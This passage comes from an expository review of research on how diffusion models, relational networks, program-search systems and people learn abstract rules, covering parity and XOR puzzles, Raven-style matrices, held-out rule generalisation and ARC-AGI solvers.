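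½ (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₃₆ − (2K − 36))²

Its slope is the same for every pixel and equals the amount by which the sum is too high or too low. If there are too many white pixels, every pixel needs a small push towards black. The network only has to compute one number, by adding, and use it for every pixel.

For a group of G pixels, the parity energy is

½ (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_G − 1)²

The slope for one pixel now includes the product of all the others in its group, so flipping any one of them reverses the slope. The network has to get every other pixel in the group right before the slope points in the correct direction.

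Noise makes this much harder as groups grow. Suppose the noise is low enough that each pixel's colour can be read correctly 90% of the time. For G = 2, the other pixel gives the right answer 90% of the time. For G = 4, the parity of the other three pixels is right about 76% of the time, since (1 + 0.8³)/2 = 0.756. This falls to 66% for G = 6, 58% for G = 9 and 50.02% for G = 36, which is barely better than chance. As G grows, the signal a network must detect to improve gets weaker, while the details of the training set stay as easy to learn as before.

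Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, give one reason why the early steps are especially unhelpful. In a parity group of three or more, any two pixels are independent, so one pixel can't be used to predict another. They proved that, because of this independence, a simple two-layer network that starts with very small weights is drawn towards a state in which it denoises each pixel from that pixel alone. Once the network is exactly in this state, further updates don't change it. Such a network produces every black-and-white image equally often, so half of its images break any given parity check.

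Their proof describes an idealised form of training, and the DiT did eventually escape for G = 3 and G = 4. But the proof helps to explain why G = 2 is so quick. The two pixels in such a group always match, so the network can pick up the connection from pairs.

In their own experiments, Lu and colleagues found no innovation window. They trained diffusion models on images of four handwritten digits in which the top two had the same sum as the bottom two. The models saw 470 of the 670 combinations that satisfy this rule. By the end of training, a DiT produced correct sums about 90% of the time and a convolutional network 20.6% of the time, but fewer than 0.5% of either model's outputs were correct combinations that it had not seen. Both went from breaking the rule to copying training examples without learning the rule in between. The two-clock explanation would predict this if 470 combinations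 were too few to learn such a rule, but Lu and colleagues did not vary the number.

### What this suggests about XOR

GenRAVEN's XOR rules are a form of parity. Under "position XOR", either none or two of the three panels in a row have an object at any given position, which is even parity with G = 3. A matrix has three rows and nine positions per panel, so it must pass 27 of these checks. "Shape XOR" applies the same check to the seven shapes: each shape must appear in none or two of the panels in a row.

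Under the "constant shape" rule, any two panels of a row already show the pattern. This would give a diffusion model an early signal to follow, which XOR largely lacks.

The idea that parity explains diffusion models' trouble with XOR is only an inference, and some of the evidence doesn't fit it. The DiT learned parity with G = 3 fairly easily, in about 10,000 steps. The diffusion models in GenRAVEN also had trouble with AND and OR rules, which, unlike parity, show up in pairs of panels. Under "shape AND", for example, a shape in the third panel must also be in the first.

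When any of the three kinds of rule applies to shapes, sizes or colours, the network also has to work out which values appear anywhere in a panel before it can compare panels, and no single number in the input encodes this. Each rule also accounts for only one in 35 training matrices, which may slow learning further. To separate these causes, researchers could train a model on "shape XOR" alone, then on "shape AND" alone, and compare rule-learning times.

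### Rules that more examples did not teach

Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, found a case in which a network did not learn a rule even with plenty of examples, so a shortage of examples is not the only obstacle.

Han and colleagues drew simple scenes, each with a coarse rule and an exact one. In one task, the picture shows the sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. The coarse rule is that the sun and the shadow are on opposite sides of the pole, and the exact rule is that the centre of the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow lie on a straight line. The other tasks used pairs of rectangles, circles or squares with a fixed relation between their sizes, such as one circle being √2 times as wide as the other. The researchers trained a diffusion model on 2,000 to 4,000 images per task, generated 2,000 new ones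 and measured them.

Between 25% and 42% of the generated images were unusable because an element was missing. Among the rest, only one image in all four tasks broke a coarse rule, but the models followed the exact rules much less well. In the task with the sun, ten images satisfied the exact rule to within 1%, and they were not copies of training images. The researchers also used R² to measure how closely the two sides of each exact rule followed a straight line. R² was close to 1 for the training images, while the generated images scored 0.85 for the sun, 0.83 for the rectangles, 0.79 for the squares and 0.57 for the circles.

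Han and colleagues then tried to improve the result for the sun. Doubling the training from 200 to 400 passes through the data raised R² from 0.19 to 0.85, but continuing to 4,000 passes did not raise it further. Increasing the training set from 4,000 images to 20,000 and then 40,000 did not help either. Using networks with two to ten times as many parameters, or images with twice the resolution, made little difference.

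Some of the error may come from the size of the pictures. At 32 × 32 pixels, the pole is between 6 and 13 pixels tall, so an error of half a pixel is 4% to 8% of its height. The smaller circle is only 3 to 10 pixels wide, and the circles had the worst score. Han and colleagues instead attribute the poor result for the circles to the lack of clear cues such as position. Their test at double resolution is evidence against the pixel explanation, but they ran it only on the sun.

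They also offer a proof that the failure comes from the training objective. In their model, an image has two patches, each with a fixed pattern of variable strength, and the rule is that the two strengths add up to one. They show that a certain two-layer network's error in this rule does not shrink to zero, however long training continues. Memorisation plays no part, because the calculation averages over all possible images instead of a finite training set.

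However, the proof assumes a network that processes each patch separately. Such a network can't use the strength of one patch to correct the other, so it could hardly learn a rule that links them. Han and colleagues also show that the ideal denoiser for these images follows the rule, so a network that could combine the patches and fitted the objective well would follow it too. The proof therefore supports only the narrower claim that a network without communication between patches can't learn the exact rule. It doesn't explain why DiT and SiT, which do combine patches, also failed in the experiments.

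### When more examples help

The two sets of results are compatible if the networks fail in different ways. In the parity task, a network that begins to copy too early never learns the rule, and more examples delay the copying. In the task with the sun, the network stopped improving long before the end of training, but it wasn't copying, so more examples could not help by delaying it.

The rules also differ in whether rounding can correct small errors. Rounding each pixel to black or white removes them from a parity image, which is either valid or not, but a shadow's length can be wrong by any amount and no rounding step corrects it. GenRAVEN is closer to parity because the program rounds every output to a whole number, and its diffusion models did improve as the training set grew from 4,000 to 400,000 matrices per rule. A threshold in the thousands is therefore plausible for rules about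 whole numbers and categories, but this reasoning doesn't show that exact rules about continuous quantities have a threshold at all.

Models can also fail to follow discrete rules for reasons other than copying. *Think Before You Paint* (2026) reports that standard diffusion models solved 8.3% of hard Sudokus drawn with handwritten digits, and that larger networks did no better. *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct* (2026) suggests that, in puzzles of this type, the network may have learned the constraints but the sampling steps don't make good use of its estimates. More training examples could help a network that has not learned the constraints, but they would do little if the problem is in the sampling.

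## Rules never shown in training

The results so far mostly measure how well networks apply a trained rule to new objects. Generalising to a new pairing of relation and attribute is harder. For example, a network might train on "constant size", "constant colour" and "shape XOR", then be tested on "constant shape", which combines a relation and an attribute it has only seen separately.

A learner needs fewer examples if it can combine familiar relations and attributes in new pairs, because it then has to learn only ten relations and four attributes instead of 40 separate rules. A learner that can't do this would need about as many examples for a 41st rule as for each of the others.

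### The five rules missing from GenRAVEN's training set

Wang and colleagues left five of their 40 rules out of training to test whether their models would apply relations to new attributes. After training, the models generated some single rows that followed a held-out rule, but no matrices that followed one in all three rows.

An ideal learner would show the same apparent failure, since none of the training matrices followed a held-out rule. After seeing 4,000 matrices for each of 35 rules, it would have good reason to conclude that the other five do not occur.

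The single rows are harder to interpret. The training rows contained no accidental second rules, so the models are very unlikely to have copied these rows from them. The models may have applied a familiar relation to a new attribute, or they may have made random mistakes that happened to fit a held-out rule. Mistakes seem more likely, because a model that treated a held-out rule like any other should sometimes have used it for a whole matrix. If each row had an independent 1% chance of following a particular held-out rule by mistake, all three rows would follow it in only one matrix in a million.

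Panel completion is a fairer test because the two finished rows show the held-out rule and the model only has to continue it. On held-out rules, the diffusion models scored at or above chance, and at least as well as GPT-2, with either sampling method. GPT-2's lead on panel completion therefore came from the rules it had trained on.

Wang and colleagues conclude that diffusion models generalise better to new rules, but they tested the held-out rules on only 250 puzzles. If random values solve these puzzles as often as they solve puzzles with trained rules, they would solve five or six by chance and could easily solve ten. Wang and colleagues also withheld the same five rules throughout, so the result may depend on which five they chose.

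Increasing the training set 1,000-fold made little difference to how well the diffusion models completed held-out rules. The extra matrices all followed the same 35 rules, so they contained no information about other pairings. Baxter's model of related tasks suggests that more rules would help more than further examples of each, but the number of training rules was fixed here.

### Four networks that pick a row

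*Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* tests new pairings more thoroughly on SimplifiedRPM, the puzzles with one sample row and two rows to choose from. Its networks classify rows and generate nothing, so their scores are not comparable with GenRAVEN's.

The researchers trained four networks from random weights on pictures of 10,000 rows for each of 35 rules. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network of the kind used to recognise photographs. ViT, the Vision Transformer, cuts a row into 27 patches and relates them to one another. WReN, the Wild Relation Network, compares the panels in pairs and adds up the results. SCL, the Scattering Compositional Learner, applies one relation-detecting module to every attribute.

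Each network learned to name the rule a row follows. For the test, the researchers dropped the naming step and kept the list of numbers the network computes just before it. They treated each list as a point in space and counted a trial as correct if the right choice lay closer to the sample than the wrong one. The networks' weights stayed fixed during the test.

They repeated this with 15 random sets of five held-out rules. No set contained the same relation twice, so every relation stayed in training with at least three other attributes. All four networks did better than chance. SCL made the fewest errors, followed by ViT, then WReN and ResNet-50, which were about equal.

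Learning a rule was a different ability from recognising the same relation in another attribute. When the networks had to name the rules behind new rows, they made far fewer errors on arithmetic rules than on logical ones if the rules had appeared in training. When the rules had been held out of training, ResNet-50, WReN and ViT made more errors on the arithmetic ones. A network can evidently learn that the third number is the sum of the first two and still fail to recognise the same relation between sizes.

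### SCL and people

The researchers then compared the networks with the 25 people who had an error rate of 27.0% on 13 pairs of rules. For each pair, they trained ten SCL networks on data that included neither rule. These networks had an error rate of 26.8% on the same trials.

SCL and people also tended to make errors on the same pairs. The rank correlation between their errors was 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty. SCL's errors had a correlation of 0.90 with people's response times, so people tended to take longer on the pairs that SCL got wrong more often. For ResNet-50 and ViT, the correlations with people's errors were 0.34 and 0.27, neither reliable. WReN's was −0.67, so it tended to make more errors on the pairs that people found easier.

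With only 13 pairs, a correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. The match between people and SCL is also imperfect across types of relation. People averaged 18% errors when the sample row followed a progression (counting "constant" as one), 20% for arithmetic and 37% for logical rules. SCL performed about equally well on arithmetic and logical rules in the random sets. People may have done better on arithmetic because both arithmetic pairs in their test concerned the number of objects, which they could count.

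SCL reached this level only after seeing 350,000 labelled rows. The comparison suggests how people might organise relations and attributes, but it isn't evidence that SCL learns from as few examples as people do.

### One relation module for every attribute

*The Scattering Compositional Learner* (Wu, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) presents SCL, a model that chooses answers in Raven's puzzles. Its first two parts turn each panel into 80 numbers, each meant to describe one attribute of one object. The third part, the relation module, takes the number in the same position from each of the nine panels and turns these nine numbers into five outputs. It repeats this for all 80 positions with the same weights. A final network scores the matrix from the resulting 400 outputs. SimplifiedRPM uses three panels, so the module receives three numbers at a time.

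Suppose item 12 stands for size and item 30 for colour. The module gives the same output for a row with sizes 3, 4 and 5 as for a row with colours 3, 4 and 5, because it receives the same values. It cannot learn "gets bigger" separately from "gets darker", so training on "size increases by one" also prepares it for "colour increases by one".

This works only if the earlier parts give each attribute its own items on a usable scale, which the training doesn't explicitly require. Wu and colleagues found that this happened anyway. One item was an almost linear function of object size, about 5 minus 2.5 times the size code. They could recover an object's attributes from the items with 99.4% accuracy when each panel contained one object, and 79.8% when objects filled a three-by-three grid.

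Nine tests each withheld a different pairing of an attribute with a relation from training. SCL chose the right answer out of eight in 90.0% of the test puzzles, two points less than on puzzles like those in its training set. CoPINet, an earlier network without a shared module, scored 34.7%, a drop of 14.6 points. Without weight sharing, SCL could not learn the task.

Every attribute in these puzzles follows some rule, which made the test easier because a solver can use the familiar rules on the other attributes to eliminate wrong answers. SimplifiedRPM removes this help because each row follows a single rule.

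### The geometry of a rule

SCL's design explains why it might generalise, but the other three networks also beat chance. The SimplifiedRPM paper explains all four networks' errors with a geometric theory of recognising new objects from a few pictures, which Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) present in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*.

Every row that follows a rule becomes a point in the network's space, and all the points for one rule form a cloud, or "manifold". Let a be the rule of the sample row and the right choice, and b the rule of the wrong choice. The size of a cloud, R², is the average squared distance of its points from their centre. The error depends on four properties of the two clouds:

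- Signal is the squared distance between the two centres, divided by the size of cloud a.
- Bias is the size of cloud b divided by the size of cloud a, minus one.
- Dimensionality, D, is roughly the number of directions in which cloud a spreads out.
- Overlap measures how far each cloud spreads along the line between the two centres.

Signal and bias come from comparing average distances. The average squared distance between two random points in cloud a is 2R²ₐ. Between a point in cloud a and a point in cloud b, it is R²ₐ + R²_b plus the squared distance between the centres. Subtracting the first average from the second and dividing by R²ₐ gives signal plus bias. If this sum is large, the wrong row is usually farther from the sample than the right one.

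Dimensionality and overlap determine how much individual distances vary around these averages. A squared distance is a sum over directions, so with many directions the random differences tend to cancel out. Spread along the line between the centres is the most harmful because it moves points of one cloud towards the other.

The four properties combine into a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ½ × (signal + bias/m) / √(1/(D × m) + overlap_b/m + overlap_a)

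Here m is the number of example rows of each rule, and it equals 1 in SimplifiedRPM. The predicted error is H(SNR), the share of a bell curve that lies more than SNR standard deviations above its mean. This gives a predicted error of 50% when the SNR is 0, 16% when it is 1 and 2% when it is 2.

This example uses invented values of 0.5 for signal, 0 for bias, 25 for dimensionality and 0.01 for each overlap. The numerator is 0.5 and the denominator is √(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 0.245. The SNR is half their ratio, 1.02, which gives an error of 15%. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

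| Change | SNR | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 15% |
| Signal falls to 0.25 | 0.51 | 30% |
| Bias falls to −0.2, because cloud b is smaller | 0.61 | 27% |
| Dimensionality rises to 100 | 1.44 | 7% |
| Each overlap rises to 0.03 | 0.79 | 21% |
| Five example rows of each rule instead of one | 1.77 | 4% |

The last line assumes that the network averages its five examples of each rule and picks the rule whose average is nearer. More examples reduce most of the noise, but not the spread of cloud a along the line between the centres, so the error would be 0.6% even with unlimited examples.

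For all four networks, the errors calculated from the clouds closely matched the measured ones. Errors differed between kinds of relation mainly because the signal differed. In SCL, for example, progressions had the highest signal and the lowest errors. Training raised the signal in every network, most in SCL, although SCL's dimensionality fell and its overlap rose.

The researchers also found that, after training, the points for the 35 trained rules lay mostly within about 35 of the many available directions. In SCL, as the signal rose, the points for held-out rules moved into the same directions. The network seems to represent a new rule using the distinctions that the trained rules required. This would explain why it beats chance but still makes errors, since it may never have learned a distinction that only the new rule requires.

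The researchers describe this squeezing as a general mechanism that trades dimensionality for signal, but the evidence varies by network. The average correlation between signal and dimensionality during training was −0.77 in SCL but only −0.12 (standard error 0.12) in ResNet-50.

### Training for good geometry

If the formula predicts errors, training a network to raise the SNR might reduce them. The researchers tried this by training SCL on the same 15 sets of rules with an objective called SNRloss. SNRloss is the sum of e^(−SNR) over pairs of training rules, so it shrinks as the clouds become easier to tell apart.

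The average SNR between trained rules was 9.66, at which the formula predicts almost no errors. On held-out rules the method's error was 16.2%, which corresponds to an SNR of about 1. Ordinary training, in which the network learns to name the rule, did not give reliably different results (p = 0.26). Prototypical loss, a common objective that pulls each row towards the average of its rule, did worse, with 22.7% errors.

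SNRloss gave the clouds for held-out rules more dimensions and less overlap than ordinary training did. But these gains did not reliably reduce errors, so the theory has been more useful for explaining errors than for preventing them. It also can't predict which new rules a network will handle, because someone has to measure the clouds for those rules first.

SCL made 26.8% errors on the 13 pairs in the human test, compared with the 16.2% reported above, so those pairs were probably harder for it than a random selection. With a different choice of pairs, SCL might not have matched people.

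### Do people store relations separately?

One possible explanation for people's success on SimplifiedRPM is that they store relations separately from attributes, roughly as SCL does, so anyone who knows "constant" can apply it to anything they can perceive.

If people store relations separately from attributes, their errors should depend mainly on the relation, but the errors also varied a lot with the attribute. People erred on 20% of "shape XOR" trials and 51% of "position XOR" trials. This is only weak evidence against separate storage, because the wrong choices followed different rules in these trials and positions may be harder to take in than shapes. SCL, whose relation module ignores attributes by design, had similarly uneven errors.

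A study of reasoning about order provides more direct evidence. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 99 people eight statements that ranked nine animals by weight, then asked which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. For about half, the statements matched the animals' real weights. The others read statements based on a shuffled ranking, which might make a dog heavier than a horse.

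The logic was the same in both groups, but the second group was less accurate, especially when the right answer contradicted the real weights. This suggests that how people reason about "heavier than" depends partly on what they know about the things being compared. The effect might be smaller in matrices, where people have no strong expectations about which shapes belong together.

### Rules as short programs

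People may instead think of a rule as a short program made of familiar steps. Someone who can recognize shapes and check whether things stay the same could then put together the rule "constant shape" without having seen it before.

Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, tested 389 people on 100 rules about lists of numbers. Each rule had 11 trials, and on each trial the participant saw an input list, typed a predicted output and then saw the right answer.

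One rule writes every number twice, so that 9, 2 becomes 9, 9, 2, 2. Nearly all participants learned it within three examples. A stranger rule outputs the third, second and first numbers of the input, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers. About half of them never learned it, and the rest usually needed three to five examples.

The researchers counted a rule as learned once a person made no more mistakes on it. Within eight trials, 54 of the 100 rules had been learned by at least half of the participants, 99 by at least one person, and only two by everyone. Average accuracy on individual rules ranged from 4.2% to 86.8%.

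Rule and colleagues also built a model, MPL, to explain how people could find such rules quickly. MPL can start from the examples and rewrite them instead of testing possible programs one after another. For the doubling rule, it memorises that 1, 3, 9, 7 becomes 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7. It then breaks this into smaller claims, such as "a list starting with 1 gives 1, 1 and then the result for the rest" and "a list starting with 3 gives 3, 3 and then the result for the rest". Finally, it lines up these claims and replaces the parts that differ with a variable, which gives "a list starting with x gives x, x and then the result for the rest".

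With 500,000 search steps per trial, MPL learned about as many rules as people did, and so did Fleet, a model that searches the same programs by making small changes to them. With 5,000 steps, MPL still learned at least 84% as many rules as before, while Fleet's performance collapsed. People typically took 14.7 seconds to answer, which is enough time for only a few dozen mental steps if each takes half a second to a second. With 20 steps, MPL still scored within the human range.

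MPL's success depends on rewriting steps that the researchers chose by hand for rules of this sort. It gave no right answers for 12 of the rules, all of which involve repeating an operation along the list. They include finding the largest number, adding up the list and reversing it, on which people averaged well above 50%. MPL also starts from scratch on each rule, so it explains how a person might find one rule but not how learning one helps with the next.

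### Saving parts for later

In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) studied how people reuse what they have built. Participants recreated black-and-white patterns on a ten-by-ten grid by combining a few simple patterns with operations such as adding, reflecting and inverting. They could save any intermediate result as a "helper" and use it in later patterns.

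The researchers wanted to know how people decide what to save. A learner could save whatever would have shortened its past solutions the most (retrospective compression) or what it expects to need later (prospective compression). In the first experiment, 30 people built 14 patterns, each an extension of an earlier one, so both strategies should work. In the second, another 30 people built 16 patterns, arranged in groups of four. The patterns in a group all contained the same hidden part, but no pattern was a useful starting point for another.

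People completed 92.4% of the patterns in the first experiment and 81.9% in the second, and all but two of them saved at least one helper. They needed about four steps per pattern in both experiments, compared with about nine using only the original pieces. Their solutions stayed about the same length as the patterns became more complex.

In the second experiment, people's helpers would have shortened the solutions to the whole sequence more than a retrospective model's helpers, and almost as much as helpers chosen with full knowledge of the sequence. They also did better than the helpers of two models based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which represented a general preference for neat patterns.

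The case for prospective compression has two weak points. By pooling the helpers that participants saved most often, the researchers filtered out individual mistakes, so a typical person's collection may have been worse. They also didn't build a model that predicts future patterns and chooses helpers accordingly, so their evidence is only that the alternatives fit less well.

The participants also didn't have to infer a rule from examples, because they could see the pattern they were building. The experiments therefore do not show that helpers reduce the number of examples people need. But they suggest how helpers could do so, since a rule that takes nine steps to state is simpler for someone who already has a name for most of it.

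### Long experience

The remaining explanation is that adults have met so many rules that few are really new to them. Programming experience made little difference in the study by Rule and colleagues. Of the 259 people who described their background, the 58% with no programming experience averaged 49% accuracy, and those with substantial experience averaged 53%. But everyone in the study had spent years counting, copying and putting things in order, and these rules draw on that experience.

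Russin and colleagues show that past experience can help in two ways. In one experiment, 40 people learned the order of seven items through trial and error. When asked which of two items ranked higher, they were more accurate the farther apart the items were in the order. People who stored the items as positions along a line would show this pattern, because distant positions are easier to tell apart.

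The same people then compared new items, using statements in front of them about neighbouring pairs. They were slower and less accurate the farther apart the items were in the order, as expected if they worked through the statements one by one. Transformers trained on such step-by-step reasoning showed the same two patterns. Erasing the stored order in these networks harmed answers about familiar items, and disabling the parts that process the statements harmed answers about new ones.

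The balance between the two strategies depended on the networks' training data. Russin and colleagues trained some networks on 100 different orders of the same items. When a few orders dominated the training, the networks did well on familiar orders and badly on new ones. When all 100 were equally common, the reverse was true. With an intermediate mixture, the networks did well on both.

A person's experience probably resembles that mixture, with some rules very common and many others rare. This could give people stored knowledge of "constant shape" as well as a slower method for rules they have never seen. If so, the number of examples a person needs depends on both the variety and the amount of their earlier experience.

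### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations are compatible, since people could build short programs from relations they learned through long experience. One test to distinguish the explanations would teach people an unfamiliar relation for number only, then show them one row in which the sizes follow it. If people store relations apart from attributes, they should recognise the relation almost immediately, but if they rely on familiarity with each pairing, they would need more rows, perhaps nearly as many as people who had never met the relation.

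Transfer would also fit the program account, but if that account is right, the number of examples needed should depend on the length of the rule. Researchers could test this by teaching half of the participants one step of a longer rule beforehand. Those participants should then need fewer examples to learn rules that contain the step, but have no advantage on equally long rules without it.

Response times could show whether people recall a rule or work it out. Researchers could teach participants an arbitrary order of seven symbols, then show them rows in which the symbol moves one, two or three places along the order. Someone who counts through the order should take longer for larger moves, and this difference should shrink if they memorize each symbol's position with practice.

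Brain recordings are harder to interpret. Sablé-Meyer (2025) reports that when people look at geometric shapes, activity in the parietal and prefrontal areas fits a description based on discrete features, and that convolutional networks do not capture this activity. Larger vision networks do capture it, however, so the recordings do not clearly support a program-like account.

Researchers can completely control a network's experience, which they can't do with a person. They could train the same network on 5, 15 or 35 rules, keeping the total number of rows the same, and test it on rules it has never seen. If errors on the new rules fell as the number of trained rules rose, varied experience could plausibly explain part of people's advantage. Running the same test with SCL and with a network that has no shared module would show how much of that variety a built-in separation can replace.

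## Building better assumptions into the model

SCL's shared relation module encodes a hand-built assumption that "constant" means the same thing for size as for colour. Designers can also build assumptions into a network's memory, its training schedule, the format of its input or the language it writes its rules in. An assumption saves examples if it holds for the rules the learner faces. If it doesn't, the learner needs extra examples to overcome it, or can't learn the rule at all.

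The methods below use no outside data. On ARC puzzles, they score far lower than pre-trained systems. For example, an agent built on a large language model reached 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026). But the scores of the methods below are easier to interpret, because knowledge from elsewhere can't explain them.

### Separating roles from fillers

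The rule "both rows contain the same three shapes" has three roles: first shape, second shape and third shape. The shapes that fill those roles in a particular puzzle, such as a diamond, a triangle and a circle, are called fillers. A network that learns roles and fillers together may be able to apply the rule only to shapes from its training set. Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020), in *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, tried to prevent this by keeping roles and fillers separate.

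Their puzzles have two rows of three cells, and the last cell is blank. If the first row holds a diamond, a triangle and a circle, and the second row starts with a circle and a diamond, the answer is a triangle. The network has an external memory, a table that it fills in as it reads the puzzle. One part of the network turns each picture into a short list of numbers and stores it there. Another part, the controller, produces a label to store beside each list. The two parts interact only through the memory, so the controller works only with labels.

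In effect, the network could label the first row A, B and C. The circle in the second row matches the picture stored under C, and the diamond matches the one under A. The controller then has to look up B, and the memory returns the triangle. The step from "C, A" to "B" is the same for any three pictures.

Sinha and colleagues used 100 small pictures of characters and held back up to 97 of them for the test. In the hardest condition, the network trained on puzzles made from the other three. Each row has six possible orders, so it learned the rule from at most 36 different examples. It then solved puzzles made entirely of the 97 new pictures almost perfectly. An LSTM, a standard network for reading sequences, did not, and neither did a simplified Neural Turing Machine, an earlier design with an external memory.

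Thirty-six examples is far fewer than the thousands per rule that GenRAVEN's networks needed, but the task was also much easier, with only one rule to learn. The component that turns pictures into numbers had also trained on all 100 pictures, so the held-back pictures were new only to the controller.

This separation limits the rules a controller can learn. If it receives only information about whether things match, it could in principle learn "constant" and the three set relations, which depend on what recurs. But it cannot tell that four objects are one more than three, so it would be unable to learn the four progressions and two arithmetic relations. Those account for 24 of GenRAVEN's 40 rules.

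Changing the input format can also build in some assumptions. In the Game of Hidden Rules, a player moves nine coloured shapes from a six-by-six board into four buckets and learns only whether each move was allowed. Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, compare two ways of showing the board to a network. One uses eight maps of the board, one for each shape and one for each colour. A red square is marked on both the "red" map and the "square" map, and the network has to learn that the two marks belong together. The other format gives each object its own list of 20 numbers for colour, shape, row and column, so the network doesn't have to learn which features belong together. However, this format has room for only nine objects, while the maps can hold up to 36.

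GenRAVEN's coding already groups the shape, size and colour of each object, so its networks did not fail for lack of this particular assumption.

### Relations inside a diffusion model

Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026) apply a similar separation to diffusion models in *Relational Abstractions for Spatial Reasoning with Diffusion Models*. They argue that these models learn what solutions look like without learning the rules behind them. Their system, RDM, works in two stages.

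The first stage learns to divide pictures into objects without any labels. A fixed number of "slots", each a list of numbers, compete to represent parts of the picture, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from the slots alone. This pushes each slot towards describing one object. The researchers then freeze this part of the system.

In the second stage, a relational module receives separate descriptions of each object's appearance and position. The appearances determine how much weight each object gives to each of the others, but the module builds its output from the positions. The output therefore mostly describes how the objects relate, and the diffusion network uses it while removing noise. During training, the module also receives the objects in the correct solution, but the researchers replace them with a blank placeholder at random. Otherwise, the network could learn to depend on information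 it won't have when it must produce the solution itself.

They tested RDM on four sets of picture puzzles. In two of them, a light-bulb puzzle called Akari and a coloured version of Sudoku, every puzzle follows the same rules. In the other two, the model has to infer the task from several context pictures, which is closer to a Raven's matrix. Performance on these improved up to threefold.

The datasets contain up to a million examples each, so the improvement is in accuracy when data is plentiful. It doesn't show that a relational module would let a diffusion model learn from fewer examples. The method also assumes that a picture divides into a limited number of objects. Matrices fit that assumption, and GenRAVEN's networks could skip the first stage because they already receive the objects as input.

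### Learning the rule before copying begins

A diffusion model that starts copying its training images before it has learned the rule needs either more images or a way to learn the rule faster. Enlarging the network is not enough. In the parity experiments by Wang and colleagues, a 12-layer network learned the rules sooner than a six-layer one, but it also memorised sooner, and it still failed when groups had nine or more pixels. They suggest three other changes but have not tested them.

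One way to build in better assumptions is to add global memory units, which would gather information from every position and send the result back to all of them. Under the parity rule, each pixel's correction depends on a product, which a unit that multiplies values could compute in one step. Such a unit would help little with rules that don't involve products, such as the rule about the total number of white pixels, which the network already learned quickly.

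Another option is an auxiliary objective, an extra training task alongside denoising. Wang and colleagues give the example of predicting the parity of partly hidden groups. Such a task could provide a clearer signal than denoising does. If three pixels in a group of four are clean and only the fourth is hidden, the three determine it exactly, whereas they give only a rough idea of it when every pixel is noisy.

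Asking about the parity of a particular group gives the rule away, because it reveals which pixels belong together. Hiding pixels at random would avoid this, but a hidden pixel is predictable only if the rest of its group is visible. With one pixel in ten hidden, the rest of the group is visible 73% of the time for groups of four (0.9³) and 31% of the time for groups of 12 (0.9¹¹).

The remaining proposal is a curriculum that starts with small groups and moves on to larger ones. The bug-sorting experiment by Rubruck and colleagues gives the general idea some support, since a helpful order of examples let more networks learn the full rule. For parity, though, the easy stage could teach a rule that is false for larger groups. A network trained on pairs learns that the two pixels in each pair always match. In groups of four, the pixels in one pair may differ as long as those in the other pair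 do too, so the network has to unlearn part of what it learned.

Latin squares, grids in which every symbol appears once in each row and once in each column, would suit a curriculum better. Wang and colleagues' network learned the row condition alone within about 1,000 steps, but its accuracy stayed well short of perfect when both conditions applied. Every Latin square satisfies the row condition, so a network that learned the rows first would have nothing to unlearn. A curriculum should therefore go from looser rules to stricter ones. Its designer must know the rules well enough to order them this way and be able to produce the easier examples.

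### Searching for short programs

A program search uses no learned weights. It tries programs in a fixed language until one turns every example input in a puzzle into its output, then runs that program on the test input. Most of the designers' assumptions are in the language, because it determines which rules are short, which are long and which are impossible to write. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) recounts that early ARC solvers tried huge numbers of chains of hand-designed operations. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 responded by removing or redesigning puzzles that this kind of brute force could solve.

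AlexNot, the system by Case and Danger, searches more selectively. It scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, equivalent to 16 of 120. It uses an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate programs, makes altered copies of the better ones and repeats. The search favours programs that are simple and make few errors on the example pairs, since the aim is to compress the examples. AlexNot's pattern-matchers steer the search towards promising changes. The system produces a range of answers weighted by probability, which is useful because the test allows two attempts.

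At 30 seconds of processor time, a puzzle costs about 0.0035 cents. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. The winning score in 2025 was 24.03% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), but on a different set of hidden puzzles, so the difference is only a rough guide to what AlexNot added.

FairlySymbolic, a similar system described in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026), also prefers short programs. Its search includes choosing how to divide the grid into objects, for example whether two cells that touch only at a corner belong together. In one puzzle, coloured dots must move towards a grey bar and turn grey. FairlySymbolic solved it with a two-step program that slides every object except the largest towards the largest until something blocks it, then recolours all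 the objects grey.

FairlySymbolic selects the simplest program that reproduces every example pair, and it uses any remaining time to search for a shorter one. Favole and colleagues used puzzles from the original ARC's training set to count how often matching programs of each length also gave the right answer to the test input.

| Steps in the program | Programs that fit all the examples | Share that also solved the test |
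|---|---|---|
| 0 (one operation on the whole grid) | 90 | 100% |
| 1 | 296 | 95% |
| 2 | 103 | 77% |
| 3 | 80 | 64% |
| 4 or more | 62 | 47% |

We would expect this from the ideal-learner calculations. There are many more long programs than short ones, so more long programs fit a few examples by accident. Hard puzzles may also need longer programs, and the counts can't separate the two effects.

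Longer searches produced more accidental fits. When Favole and colleagues raised the time limit from 840 to 3,840 seconds per puzzle, FairlySymbolic fitted the examples of ten ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles instead of seven, but it still solved only three. AlexNot solved 16 on the same set in far less time, so the language and the search method must matter more than the search time.

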